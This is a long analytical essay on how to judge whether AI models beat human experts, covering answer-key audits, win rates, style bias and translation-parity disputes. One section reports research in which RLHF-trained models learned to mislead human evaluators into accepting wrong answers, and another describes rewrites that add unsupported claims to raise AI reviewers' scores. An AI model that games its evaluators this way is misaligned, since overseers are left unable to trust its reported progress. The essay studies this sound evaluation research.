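| Right on average, but erratic | 5, 35 | 35, 65 | 65, 95 | 1,800 | 450 | 4 |
| Rates everyone alike | 48, 52 | 48, 52 | 48, 52 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Steady, but backwards | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |

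The index identifies the erratic doctor and the one who can't tell patients apart. But the doctor who has the risks backwards gets the same top mark as the accurate one, because the calculation doesn't use the true risks. Few real doctors would reverse a scale, but one who consistently rated patients by some irrelevant feature would also pass.

The index partly reflects skill. Among twelve experienced golfers putting at targets, ranking by the index, which was calculated only from how far each ball rolled, had a correlation of 0.68 with ranking by how close the balls stopped to the target. Among twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. The index is therefore useful for dropping poor judges from a panel, but it can't show that the remaining judges are good. It is useless for comparing people with models, because a language model set to give the same output every time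 has no inconsistency, so its index is infinite unless it rates every case alike.

### Letting a model dispute the key

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, use a model's objections to correct the key. They work with long research reports written by AI systems, and the task is to decide whether the scientific literature supports each claim. Their method, called audit-then-score, goes as follows:

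1. Experts label each claim and write down their reasons. This is the first version of the key.
2. A model labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it must supply its own reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the key if the model's case is stronger.
4. Only then does the model get its score, against the corrected key.

To test the answer key, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. In 120 of these, they had altered a sentence to introduce an error. The other 23 were narrow statements that a cited source clearly supported. The experts were PhD students who had each published in the field, and they chose the reports they felt most confident about. They knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, they were right on 60.8 percent of the hidden claims.

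This figure probably understates the experts' accuracy on the rest of the report. Most of the hidden claims were false, so someone who rejected every one would have scored 84 percent, whereas only 27 percent of the ordinary claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported. The experts mostly failed by accepting plausible sentences with a planted error.

The experts then audited three AI systems in turn, each stronger than the one before. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 percent, then 85.3, then 90.9. Huang and colleagues' percentages for the first audit correspond to these counts:

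| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The model was right on 40 of the 63 contested claims, a true share of 63 percent. The audit reached the right verdict on 51 of the 63, so judge accuracy was 81 percent. The audit was about as accurate when the model was right (32 of 40) as when the expert was (19 of 23). This is encouraging because the experts were reviewing their own earlier answers and might have defended them or deferred to the model.

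No comparison group of experts looked again without a model, so some of the gain may come from the second look itself. That part is probably small, because the experts corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the model had got wrong. The three audits together took only about a third of the experts' total time, and the original labelling took the rest.

### When the physicists' solutions were wrong

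Experts sometimes concede that a model was right and they were wrong, even on problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars.

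At first Astra seemed to have failed on several more problems. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once they had corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. The one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for an equation producing a given curve, and the problem's solution depended partly on a play on words in the question.

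If the original solutions count as the experts' own attempts, Astra got one problem wrong and the experts got several wrong, each in their own speciality. This is better evidence of superiority than most scores against a key, because the people with the most reason to defend the original answers abandoned them. But it was not a contest with the best physicists at their most careful, since many contributors had adapted an old calculation without the checking that a publication would get, and some had used AI tools themselves. Chandra and colleagues also limit their conclusion to concrete calculations, and report that in their experience current systems lack physicists' taste in choosing problems.

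In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six published physics tests by having faculty and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields. The reviewers traced 194 of the 308 errors to faulty questions or reference solutions, and 95 to grading programs that failed to recognise a correct answer. The other 19 were the model's own mistakes.

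### Does reviewing only the disputes favour the model?

One objection is that such reviews can only raise the model's score. The score goes up when the model's answer differs from the key and reviewers decide the model was right, but when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody checks it and it is still marked correct.

This problem arose in medical testing long before it arose in AI. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, calls the practice discrepant resolution and warns against it. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A third, fully reliable test is used on the other nine and agrees with the new test on eight. The new test then appears to be right on 219 patients, or 99.5 percent. But both tests were wrong on seven of the 211 patients where they agreed, so the new test's real accuracy is 96.4 percent. The guidance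 adds that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement, because the review can turn disagreements into agreements but can't turn agreements into disagreements.

The new test still leads the old one by seven patients, because the agreed cases affect both tests' error counts equally. But the partial review makes both counts too low. The new test really makes 8 errors and the old test 15, but after the partial review they seem to make 1 and 8.

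The objection becomes much more serious when the model is compared with someone other than the author of the key. Suppose a key has 40 wrong answers, a model spots 20 of them, and a human expert taking the same test spots the other 20. If reviewers check only the answers the model disputes, the model gains 20 marks and the expert gains none. The model then wrongly appears better than the expert, although they did equally well and the reviewers may have made no mistakes.

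Some of the physics results have this weakness. In four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and they dropped the faulty ones. On the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, this removed 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 is 82 percent, so dropping questions the model had failed is enough to explain the whole rise. Choosing questions based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures alone may also have affected the ranking. Before the review, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were within half a point of each other. Afterwards, GPT-5.6-Sol led the other two by three and six points.

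The other two tests are more convincing. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, the reviewers checked every question, including those the model had passed. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent, which is too large a rise to be explained by dropping one question.

How much the unchecked items matter also depends on the kind of answer. In Huang and colleagues' first audit, when the labels are reduced to supported and unsupported, the expert and the model agreed on 80 hidden claims, and both were wrong on 16 of them. Two evaluators can easily agree on a wrong answer when there are only two options. The answers to Chandra and colleagues' problems are numbers that nobody could guess, so an expert and a model who are both wrong will rarely reach the same number unless they started from the same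 faulty formula. The lack of a full review therefore only slightly weakens the case for Astra.

### Auditing the agreed items too

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreed items along with the disputed ones. If a fraction d of the items are disputed, the model's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=d\,a_{\text{disputed}}+(1-d)\,a_{\text{agreed}}$$

where each a is the share of those items on which the review finds the model right. When a human expert is also taking the test, the expert's disputes with the key should lead to a review just as the model's do. Reviewers should see all the items in one shuffled pile, without knowing which are disputed or whose answer is whose. Huang and colleagues came close to this when they checked ExpertQA, an older set of expert-labelled claims. They gave 30 disputed claims to experts who saw neither the original label nor the model's verdict, and the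 experts sided with the model on 28. That is strong evidence about the disputed claims, but they did not check the agreed ones.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, had experts review the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all 21 models got right. *From Small to Large* (2026) reviewed medical questions in a similar way, but used Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. The auditor saw each question and its answer key but no model's answer, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every objection. Objections survived this review for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 sampled from those that all twelve had answered correctly.

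Finding no errors in 60 agreed questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5 percent among the agreed items. A bigger worry is that the auditor is also a language model. If twelve models and the key all repeat the same outdated medical advice, a thirteenth model may well repeat it too. Having doctors review the same 60 questions would be a better check, especially if they trained somewhere other than where the key's writers did.

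## Blind head-to-head comparison by experts

Experts can only write an answer key for questions that have an answer someone can write down. A professor can explain a court decision well in many ways, and a nurse can write many good care plans for one patient. For work like this, evaluators show an expert two responses to the same task and ask which is better. When one response is from a model and the other is from a human expert, and the judge doesn't know which is which, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's work is its win rate against human experts.

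Some evaluators let judges declare a tie, and others make them choose. A judge who has to choose but can't tell which answer is better picks more or less at random, which pulls the win rate towards 50 percent. When ties are allowed, the result depends on how the evaluator counts them. If a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, its score is 40 percent if only wins count, 60 percent if ties count as wins, and 50 percent if each tie counts as half a win. The model did exactly as well as the people it faced, but the first figure makes it look worse and the second makes it look better.

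### Turning choices into a ranking

A plain win rate depends on the opposition, so evaluators often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength ξᵢ. The probability that judges prefer i to j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two strengths, and it follows the same curve as the Elo formula for chess, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. A 75 percent win rate corresponds to a difference of 1.1, or about 190 Elo points.

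The model can rank competitors that never meet, because it multiplies odds. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss, or about 86 percent of the time. This works if one number can describe each competitor, but less well if A's answers are accurate, B's are brief and C's are well organised, because judges may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

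In chess, strength means winning games. Here it means being chosen by a particular group of judges.

### Sixteen contracts professors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison on questions that first-year law students ask about contracts. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 from 14 US law schools took part. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine and ten about policy. The other ten applied the law to invented facts, such as a man who offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and tries to withdraw the offer halfway through.

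Each professor then answered about ten questions that other professors had written. Salinas and colleagues told them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro without reference material and NotebookLM with access to the casebook, answered all 40 questions. Both were told to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions.

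Finally, the professors judged the answers. They saw a question with two unlabelled answers in random order, at least one of them from a model, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie and never judged their own answers. In trial runs, a choice took about 45 seconds.

The professors made 2,918 choices. In comparisons between a model and a professor, the models won 75.33 percent of the time (75.92 percent for Gemini and 74.75 percent for NotebookLM). All sixteen judges preferred the models overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56 percent. Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average, they flagged the models' answers 3.53 percent of the time and the professors' answers 12.06 percent of the time. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1 percent to almost 40 percent.

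Haste probably explains some of this, since a professor with three minutes and no casebook can easily misremember a case. Unfamiliar topics explain very little, because professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as having needed research, and leaving these out barely changed the result. So the comparison is with a contracts professor answering as quickly as they would in office hours. That is a sensible standard for a student with a quick question, but a low one for the claim that a model knows more contract law than professors do.

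### Was the best professor really the best?

The sixteen professors' win rates in comparisons with the models ranged from 2.96 to 51.15 percent. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

A rough calculation shows why. Gemini won about 60 percent of its direct comparisons with NotebookLM, which puts it 0.39 units higher. The best professor won slightly more than half of all comparisons with the two systems, which puts that professor slightly above the midpoint between them. The direct results differed slightly from this order, since one professor finished ahead of Gemini, though not by a statistically significant margin, and none finished ahead of NotebookLM.

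The best professor's 51 percent is probably partly luck, because the 2,918 choices average at most about 180 per professor. If all sixteen professors had a true win rate of 25 percent, the luckiest would still have scored about 31 percent. Since 51 percent is far above that, this professor was almost certainly better than average.

But those votes concern only about ten answers per professor, and a professor may have happened to draw questions on favourite topics. Suppose the win rates of a professor's individual answers typically vary by 20 percentage points around that professor's average. Luck in the draw of ten questions then moves the professor's score by about 6 points, on top of about 3.5 from luck in the votes. Given this noise and the spread of scores the study found, the best guess for the top professor's true win rate is about 44 percent. The 20-point figure is invented, but evaluators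 need some correction of this kind whenever they pick the best expert by score.

Without the correction, the top scorer's luck sets the bar too high, which can hide a model's superiority. The bar can also be too low, because the best of sixteen volunteers may be well below the best in the field. A random selection of sixteen from the sixty would have had a 27 percent chance of including the single best and an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the top five. The real sample was probably stronger than a random one. Professors at the fourteen highest-ranked schools made up 38 percent of participants but 22 percent of those invited. The paper's co-authors also include sixteen law professors from fourteen schools, evidently the participants, and three of them wrote the casebook. Still, the sixty were only the users of one book, so the best in the field may not have been among them.

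Evaluators can remove the luck by using half of the questions to choose the best expert and the other half to compare that expert with the model. With ten answers per professor, each half has only five, which is too few. Evaluators who want to test a claim about top experts would do better to name a few in advance and have each answer a hundred questions.

### What the professors' agreement shows

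Without a right answer to check against, Salinas and colleagues used agreement between judges to show that they applied a shared professional standard. In comparisons of Gemini with a professor that at least two judges had seen, two judges made the same choice about 77 percent of the time on policy questions, 68 percent on questions about a case or statute, and 65 percent on doctrine and invented facts.

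Some agreement is inevitable when everyone tends to prefer the model, so Salinas and colleagues compared these figures with a minimum, which is |1 − 2p| if a fraction p of the judges of a pair chose Gemini. The observed agreement was often well above this minimum.

Agreement above the minimum possible level is much weaker evidence than it seems, because agreement can never fall below that minimum. Suppose five judges split three to two. Four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree, so agreement is 40 percent, while the minimum is 20 percent. Coin flips would often produce an excess like this.

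A better baseline is the agreement expected between two judges who choose independently at random, each picking Gemini 76 percent of the time. They would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63 percent of pairs. Actual agreement was barely higher than that on doctrine and invented facts (65 percent) but clearly higher on policy (77 percent), which is surprising because the policy questions seem the most open to personal opinion.

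Another result is better evidence that the judges shared a standard. Judges were more likely to prefer a professor's answer to a model's if the other judges rated that professor highly. A general preference for the models can't explain this, so the judges must have been responding to some of the same qualities.

### The ceiling on a win rate

When judges make mistakes, even a perfect model loses some comparisons. Assume that one answer in each pair is better, and that every judge independently chooses it with probability r, the judge accuracy. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is

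$$a=r^2+(1-r)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement of 0.68, as on the questions about a case or statute, implies r = 0.8. The model's win rate w follows from r and the true share c in the same way as its marks on contested items under an imperfect answer key:

$$w=cr+(1-c)(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{w-(1-r)}{2r-1}$$

A model that is always better has c = 1 and wins only 80 percent of the time. A win rate of 75 percent is thus close to the maximum and implies c = (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 0.92.

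| Agreement between judges | Judge accuracy, and highest possible win rate | True share implied by a 75 percent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The last column is suspect because, for the same win rate, the model looks better after the correction when the judges agree less. The formula treats every disagreement as a judge's mistake and assumes that these mistakes have lowered the model's win rate. But one professor may want a short answer for a confused student while another wants the exceptions included. Neither is mistaken, and there may be no better answer to count in c.

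The calculation also uses one value of r for every pair, although real judges find it easier to reject a terrible answer than to choose between two good ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the chance that the weaker answer wins depend on the gap in strength. Under that model, a 75 percent win rate might mean that the AI model is slightly better on almost every question, or that it is much better on most questions and worse on the rest. The win rate alone is not enough to determine which.

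The ceiling also limits ratings. If r stays fixed at 0.8, a model that is always better can never be rated more than about 240 Elo points above the people it faces, however much it improves.

Having several judges vote on each pair raises the ceiling on a better model's win rate if their errors are independent. But voting lowers the win rate when most experts miss the same merit. Suppose a model's answer is always better, but for a reason that leads only 40 percent of judges to choose it. It wins 40 percent of comparisons with one judge and about 35 percent when three independent judges decide by majority, and its win rate keeps falling as the panel grows.

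### A taste for long answers would give the same numbers

The figure of 0.92 depends on the assumption that the judges are looking for the better answer. Suppose instead that they ignore the law entirely, that each chooses the longer answer with probability 0.8, and that the model's answer is longer in 92 percent of pairs. Judges still agree 68 percent of the time, and the model still wins 75 percent of comparisons. Yet its answers could be legally better in 92 percent of pairs, half of them, or very few. The calculation gives only how often the model's answer has more of whatever the judges respond to, so even perfect agreement can't prove that their verdicts are valid.

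Length did matter to the professors. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer and used a regression to predict the judges' choices from differences in these features between the two answers.

| Feature | Effect on the log-odds of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | +0.63 |
| Pedagogical support, such as questions to the student | −0.37 |
| Ease of reading | −0.26 |
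| Confident tone | +0.06 |
| Legal references | −0.06 |
| Signs of nuanced reasoning | +0.02 |
| Structural organisation | −0.01 |

Only the first three effects are statistically significant. The features are standardised, so an answer one standard deviation longer has nearly twice the odds of winning. The professors tended to choose answers that were harder to read and did less to guide the student, though teaching guides recommend the opposite.

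The length effect isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer answer may contain an exception that the shorter one left out. It also doesn't explain the whole result, because the models won more often than the seven features predicted, and the difference was largest in the pairs where the features most favoured the professor. Salinas and colleagues conclude that better content probably explains part of the remaining advantage. That is plausible, but the regression can't distinguish content from unmeasured qualities of prose, such as polish. Experiments that change an answer's style but keep its content fixed separate the two better.

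Some of the study's other results make it unlikely that taste explains everything. Both models won about 77 percent of comparisons on questions about a case or statute, which is at least as well as they did on other kinds of questions. A professor who teaches a case every year knows what the court decided, so a well-written misstatement should lose. The harm flags are further evidence of this, because judges used them to mark defects rather than preferences. However, the same judges gave the flags in the same quick session, so the flags would reflect only the errors that a professor notices in under a minute.

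Salinas and colleagues also tested whether the strongest professors could see flaws in answers that impressed everyone else. They measured a judge's strength by how often that judge's own answers had won, and found no clear tendency for stronger professors to judge the models differently. With only sixteen judges, the test could easily have missed such a tendency. A more basic problem is that colleagues' votes determined who counted as strong, so a professor whose insights the other fifteen didn't recognize would count as a weak judge.

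As a further check, a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judged the same pairs. It agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the professor who did so most. It then judged 42,652 new comparisons and ranked all eleven AI systems above the average professor, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. The professors' choices are evidently predictable, but Maverick could have predicted them either by recognising sound law or by favouring fuller answers, as the professors may have done.

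This is fairly good evidence that the models' answers were better than what a typical professor writes in three minutes, but weak evidence about the best professors. The professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. Marking the answers to those 24 as right or wrong, and comparing the marks with the votes, would have been an easy improvement.

### Real work from 44 occupations

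Judges can take much longer over a comparison than the law professors did. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over an hour on each comparison. The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. One task is to draw up a plan of a band's equipment on stage, and others require spreadsheets, slides or legal documents. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

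For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their rankings. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human professional's work. The models were therefore compared with one experienced person per task, a standard closer to the average expert than to the best.

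Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. The human expert's work was better in the other 52.4 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching the experts, which is fair.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate, doing especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 48 percent on PowerPoint files and 14 percent on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22 percent. Part of that contrast may come from the tasks, since different occupations use different formats.

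GPT-5 often lost because of presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues gave it general instructions to check its files before submitting them, for example by converting each page to an image and looking for cut-off text, and its win rate rose by about five points. The judges were right to mark down the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, because a client would care about them. But a win rate that combines layout with accuracy can't show which model has better professional judgment.

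The graders were not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have graded it more generously or more harshly.

### Where 71 percent agreement leaves the newest scores

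Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71 percent of the time, so an hour of study evidently did not remove the disagreement between judges. This figure isn't directly comparable with the law professors', because a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counts as half an agreement. Experts who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56 percent on this measure, compared with 50 percent under forced choice.

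Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review tasks on which an earlier expert had preferred a human's work to GPT-5's. In about 23 percent of ratings, the new experts disagreed and considered GPT-5's work better. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29 percent, and most often rated it acceptable but worse than the human's. They could tell that a colleague had already preferred the human's work, which may have made them reluctant to disagree.

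The scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of comparisons and GPT-5.4 83.0 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the newest published figures comparing models with professionals.

OpenAI did not state in the April announcement who had graded the work. Besides human experts, *GDPval* has an automated grader, built on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and it did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider it a full substitute for experts. If a model graded the newest results, they reflect that model's preferences, which may differ from those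 of experts.

Even if experts did the grading, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent is hard to interpret. If there were no ties and two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, each would pick the better work about 82 percent of the time, so a model that was always better would win about 82 percent of comparisons. GPT-5.5 probably scored higher because its score includes ties and because experts make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly better. Without the number of ties, nobody can work out the true share of comparisons in which GPT-5.5's work was better.

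The score also changed little from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version for more demanding work, scored 82.3 percent, lower than the standard version. This could be a ceiling effect, where even a much better model gains very little, or the models may have been about equally good at these tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among the advantages of a win rate, because evaluators can replace the human's work with that of ever stronger models. This keeps the contest close, but the win rate then no longer measures how the model compares with people. Judges may also find it harder to choose between two excellent pieces of work than between a good one and a bad one.

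In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings instead of a win rate against professionals. The ratings came from a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, and were 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5. On the Elo scale, a 12-point difference means that Fable 5 should win about 52 percent of comparisons between the two.

By November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The scale sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, and models hold the top fifteen places. Artificial Analysis describes the comparisons as blind but does not say there who the judges are.

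These ratings can show that judges prefer one model to another, but a 266-point lead over DeepSeek's model doesn't show how a model compares with a lawyer or an engineer. The professionals' original work for the 220 tasks still exists. If experts judged it against the models' work in the same blind comparisons, the professionals would get a rating on the same scale.

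## How style, persuasion and known authorship sway expert judges

If experts compared the professionals' original work with the newest models' work, the result would show which they prefer but not why. Anyone judging a finished piece of work sees its length, tone and layout along with its content, and often gets a hint of who wrote it. Some of this has nothing to do with quality but still affects the win rate.

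### Two ways to win a comparison

Split the gap in strength in the Bradley–Terry formula into Δq, the difference in quality, and Δs, the pull of everything else that moves judges:

$$P(\text{judges prefer the model})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta q+\Delta s)}}$$

Suppose a model's reports are slightly worse than an expert's, with Δq = −0.5, but much more polished, with Δs = 1.6. The sum is 1.1, so judges prefer the model's report 75 percent of the time, just as they would if it were clearly better and equally polished. Judges can also underrate a model whose reports are better if they dislike how the reports read.

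Experts have good reason to use such cues. A colleague who writes in detail and with confidence about a court case has usually read it. A language model writes polished prose whether or not it has the facts right, so polish is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a model's work than in a colleague's. When the law professors favoured longer answers, they may have been applying a rule that works well for judging people.

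### Training a model to win approval

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model toward answers with higher predicted ratings. This reinforces any trait that raises ratings, whether or not it makes the answers better.

A simple calculation shows when this goes wrong. Suppose people's approval of an answer is the sum of its quality and its style, and that the two vary independently, with normal distributions, among the answers a model might give. If training selects answers with higher approval, the share of the gain that is real quality is

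$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

where σ_q and σ_s are the standard deviations of quality and style. If both vary equally, half of the gain is real. On a task so hard that the model's attempts are all about equally poor, σ_q is small. If it is a fifth of σ_s, only about 4 percent of the gain is real. The same thing happens when the answers do differ in quality but the judges can't see the differences, which is the situation of experts judging a model that has surpassed them.

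*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on tasks with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers used two training signals for the reading questions, one from general user preferences and one from ratings of that task.

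| Task | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general signal | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific signal | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' answers were barely more often correct than before, so anyone relying on these evaluators would have reported progress that had not happened. On the reading questions with the task-specific signal, the evaluators chose wrongly between two options more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so less effort does not explain their errors. Wrong answers from models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

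The evaluators were students and freelance workers rather than leading experts, and the models were small ones from 2023. More seriously, researchers who re-examined the code in 2025 argued on the forum LessWrong that bugs in the training setup had produced much of the effect. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The calculation above is still a reason to expect some effect of this kind, but the percentages in the table are a poor guide to its size in current models.

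### How machine translation reached parity in 2018

Translation researchers were disputing claims of human parity well before chatbots. In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated news as well as people did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Under that definition, noisy judges make parity easier to reach, because noise makes a real difference harder to detect. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

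Two groups re-examined the claim within months, using translations Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between a machine and a human translation of either single sentences or whole articles.

| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the human (%) |
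|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22 | 29 | 50 |

Even professionals found no clear difference in how well the human and machine translations conveyed the meaning when they saw one sentence at a time, though they preferred the human version for fluency. The machine system had translated every sentence separately, so it could give the same company or app several different names in one article. Only someone reading the whole article would notice.

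Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. The human translations in the test, they found, also had serious flaws.

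So four choices had helped create the parity: isolated sentences, non-professional judges, source text that was itself partly translated, and imperfect human translations as the comparison. None of these looks like a bias toward machines, and all were common practice at the time.

The field has since changed its methods. In 2025, the organisers of WMT, the main annual translation contest, gave systems whole documents, employed professional annotators to mark errors and deliberately chose harder texts. They subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Current language models can read a whole document before translating it, so they don't have the weakness that exposed the 2018 system. The old result is therefore not evidence against them, but testing whether they match the best translators requires the same precautions.

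### When judges are told who wrote it

Being told who wrote a text can change how people judge it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave 696 people poems by famous poets and ChatGPT imitations. They told one group that a person had written the poems, another that an AI had, and a third nothing. People told that an AI wrote the poems rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities than people told that a person did, regardless of who actually wrote them. The group told nothing rated the imitations higher than the real poems.

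Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, presented passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions written by GPT-4 with correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. The 556 human participants showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points toward work labelled as human. Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points, so replacing the people with models would have increased the bias.

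These were ordinary readers judging literature, where many people care that a person wrote the work. An engineer checking a calculation may not care, or may trust a machine more. In the literary cases, the label would hide an AI's superiority, since readers would mark down a better text because an AI wrote it.

Removing authorship labels solves only part of the problem, because judges can still guess who wrote each piece. Evaluators could ask judges for their guesses after the verdict and check whether the two correlate. A correlation would still leave the cause uncertain, because a judge who dislikes AI may mark down what looks like AI work, but a judge may also guess that a piece is by an AI because it contains a kind of error that only models make.

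### AI judges and AI prose

Experts are expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether rewording alone changes such a judge's assessment. They showed a GPT model an AI review of each of 60 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, then had it rewrite the paper. Each rewrite took one prompt, cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments.

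The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Clearer writing could deserve a slightly higher score, but some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, which should have lowered it. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, as one would expect if models favour text from their own family.

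Different models' judgments also tend to agree. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. At least some of this agreement probably comes from shared preferences, because the same rewrites raised the scores that several models gave. Some of it might also reflect merits that people miss.

### Claude's reviews against those of paid experts

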